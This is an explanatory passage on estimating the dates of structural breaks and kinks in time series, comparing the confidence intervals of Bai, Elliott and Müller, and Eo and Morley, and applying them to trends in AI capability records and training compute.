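Bai (1997), in *Estimation Of A Change Point In Multiple Regression Models*, derived the large-sample distribution of the least-squares break date, from which researchers calculate the usual confidence intervals. Eo and Morley (2015), in *Likelihood-ratio-based confidence sets for the timing of structural breaks*, give the expected length of such an interval. For a jump of d in a series without a trend, a 95% interval covers about

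22·(sigma/d)² observations

A jump of 2 sigma gives an interval of 5.5 observations, and a jump of 1 sigma gives 22. The interval's length does not depend on the number of observations, because results far from the break add little information about its exact date.

Bai's theory assumes a break so large that any reasonable test would find it, leaving only its exact date in doubt. Elliott and Müller (2004), in *Confidence Sets for the Date of a Single Break*, calculated how often the 95% intervals contain the true date when the break is smaller. Their large-sample figures depend on the jump in sigmas multiplied by the square root of the number of observations. The first column of the table gives the corresponding jump in sigmas for a series of 16 results.

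| Jump in a series of 16 | Power of a 5% test, break in the middle | True date inside the interval, break in the middle | True date inside the interval, break after 20% of the series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sigma | 44% | 56% | 48% |
| 2 sigma | 95% | 86% | 79% |
| 3 sigma | over 99% | 93% | 91% |
| 4 sigma | over 99% | 94% | 93% |

Even when the test detects a break 95% of the time, the interval for the break's date misses the true date in 14% of cases. The intervals are too narrow partly because their length depends on the estimated size of the jump, and searching for the date tends to exaggerate that size. When the break is small, noise can also move the estimated date almost anywhere in the series.

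A break can matter in practice and still be too small for the usual confidence interval for its date to be accurate. For 180 quarters of US output growth, Elliott and Müller calculate that this interval is reasonably accurate only if yearly growth changed by more than about 3.5 percentage points, which would be a very large change for an economy.

Their alternative method tests every possible break date in turn. For each date, the researcher allows for a break there and tests for another break elsewhere. If the assumed date is wrong, the real break remains in the data and the test tends to reject that date. The confidence set contains every date the test does not reject, and in large samples it includes the true date 95% of the time, however small the break.

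However, these sets are often very wide. In simulations by Eo and Morley, with 500 observations and a jump of about one standard deviation, they covered 43 observations on average, compared with 23 for Bai's intervals. Eo and Morley's method keeps the dates at which the model fits nearly as well as at the best date, and its sets averaged 14 observations. With 500 observations, all three methods included the true date at least 95% of the time, but Bai's intervals did so less often in smaller samples.

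Keeping every date that fits nearly as well as the best one also works for the kink in the Capabilities Index. If the errors are independent and normal with equal variance, the 17 records are compatible at the 95% level with a kink at any date from July 2023 to January 2025. This range includes the release of the first reasoning models, which falls less than a month outside Epoch AI's 90% interval.

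### Telling 2010 from 2012

A confidence interval around a jump in 2012 rules out 2010 only if it extends less than two years to each side. For a jump of size d, Bai's interval extends about 11·(sigma/d)² observations each way, so with one result a year, the jump must be larger than about 2.3 sigma. This threshold is too low for AI records, because the formula ignores the trend and gives intervals that are too narrow in short series.

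For a kink, the date is the point where the old and new lines cross. Its standard error is roughly the uncertainty in the vertical gap between the lines at the break, divided by the difference between their slopes. If the kink is in the middle of n evenly spaced results, this gives

standard error of the date = 4·sigma/(c·√n)

where c is the change in slope per year.

Dating a kink to within two years takes a larger change in slope than detecting one. With 20 yearly results and a known date, a test has 80% power to detect a slope change of 0.46 sigma a year. If the date is unknown, a 95% interval for the date of a kink that size extends about four years in each direction. Narrowing the interval to two years in each direction takes a slope change of about 0.95 sigma a year.

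In the 17 record-setting training runs that Sevilla and colleagues collected, the slope rose by 1.1 doublings a year and sigma was about two doublings. The standard error of the break date is therefore about 1.8 years, and a 95% interval extends almost four years in each direction. An interval centred on 2010 would run from 2006 to 2014.
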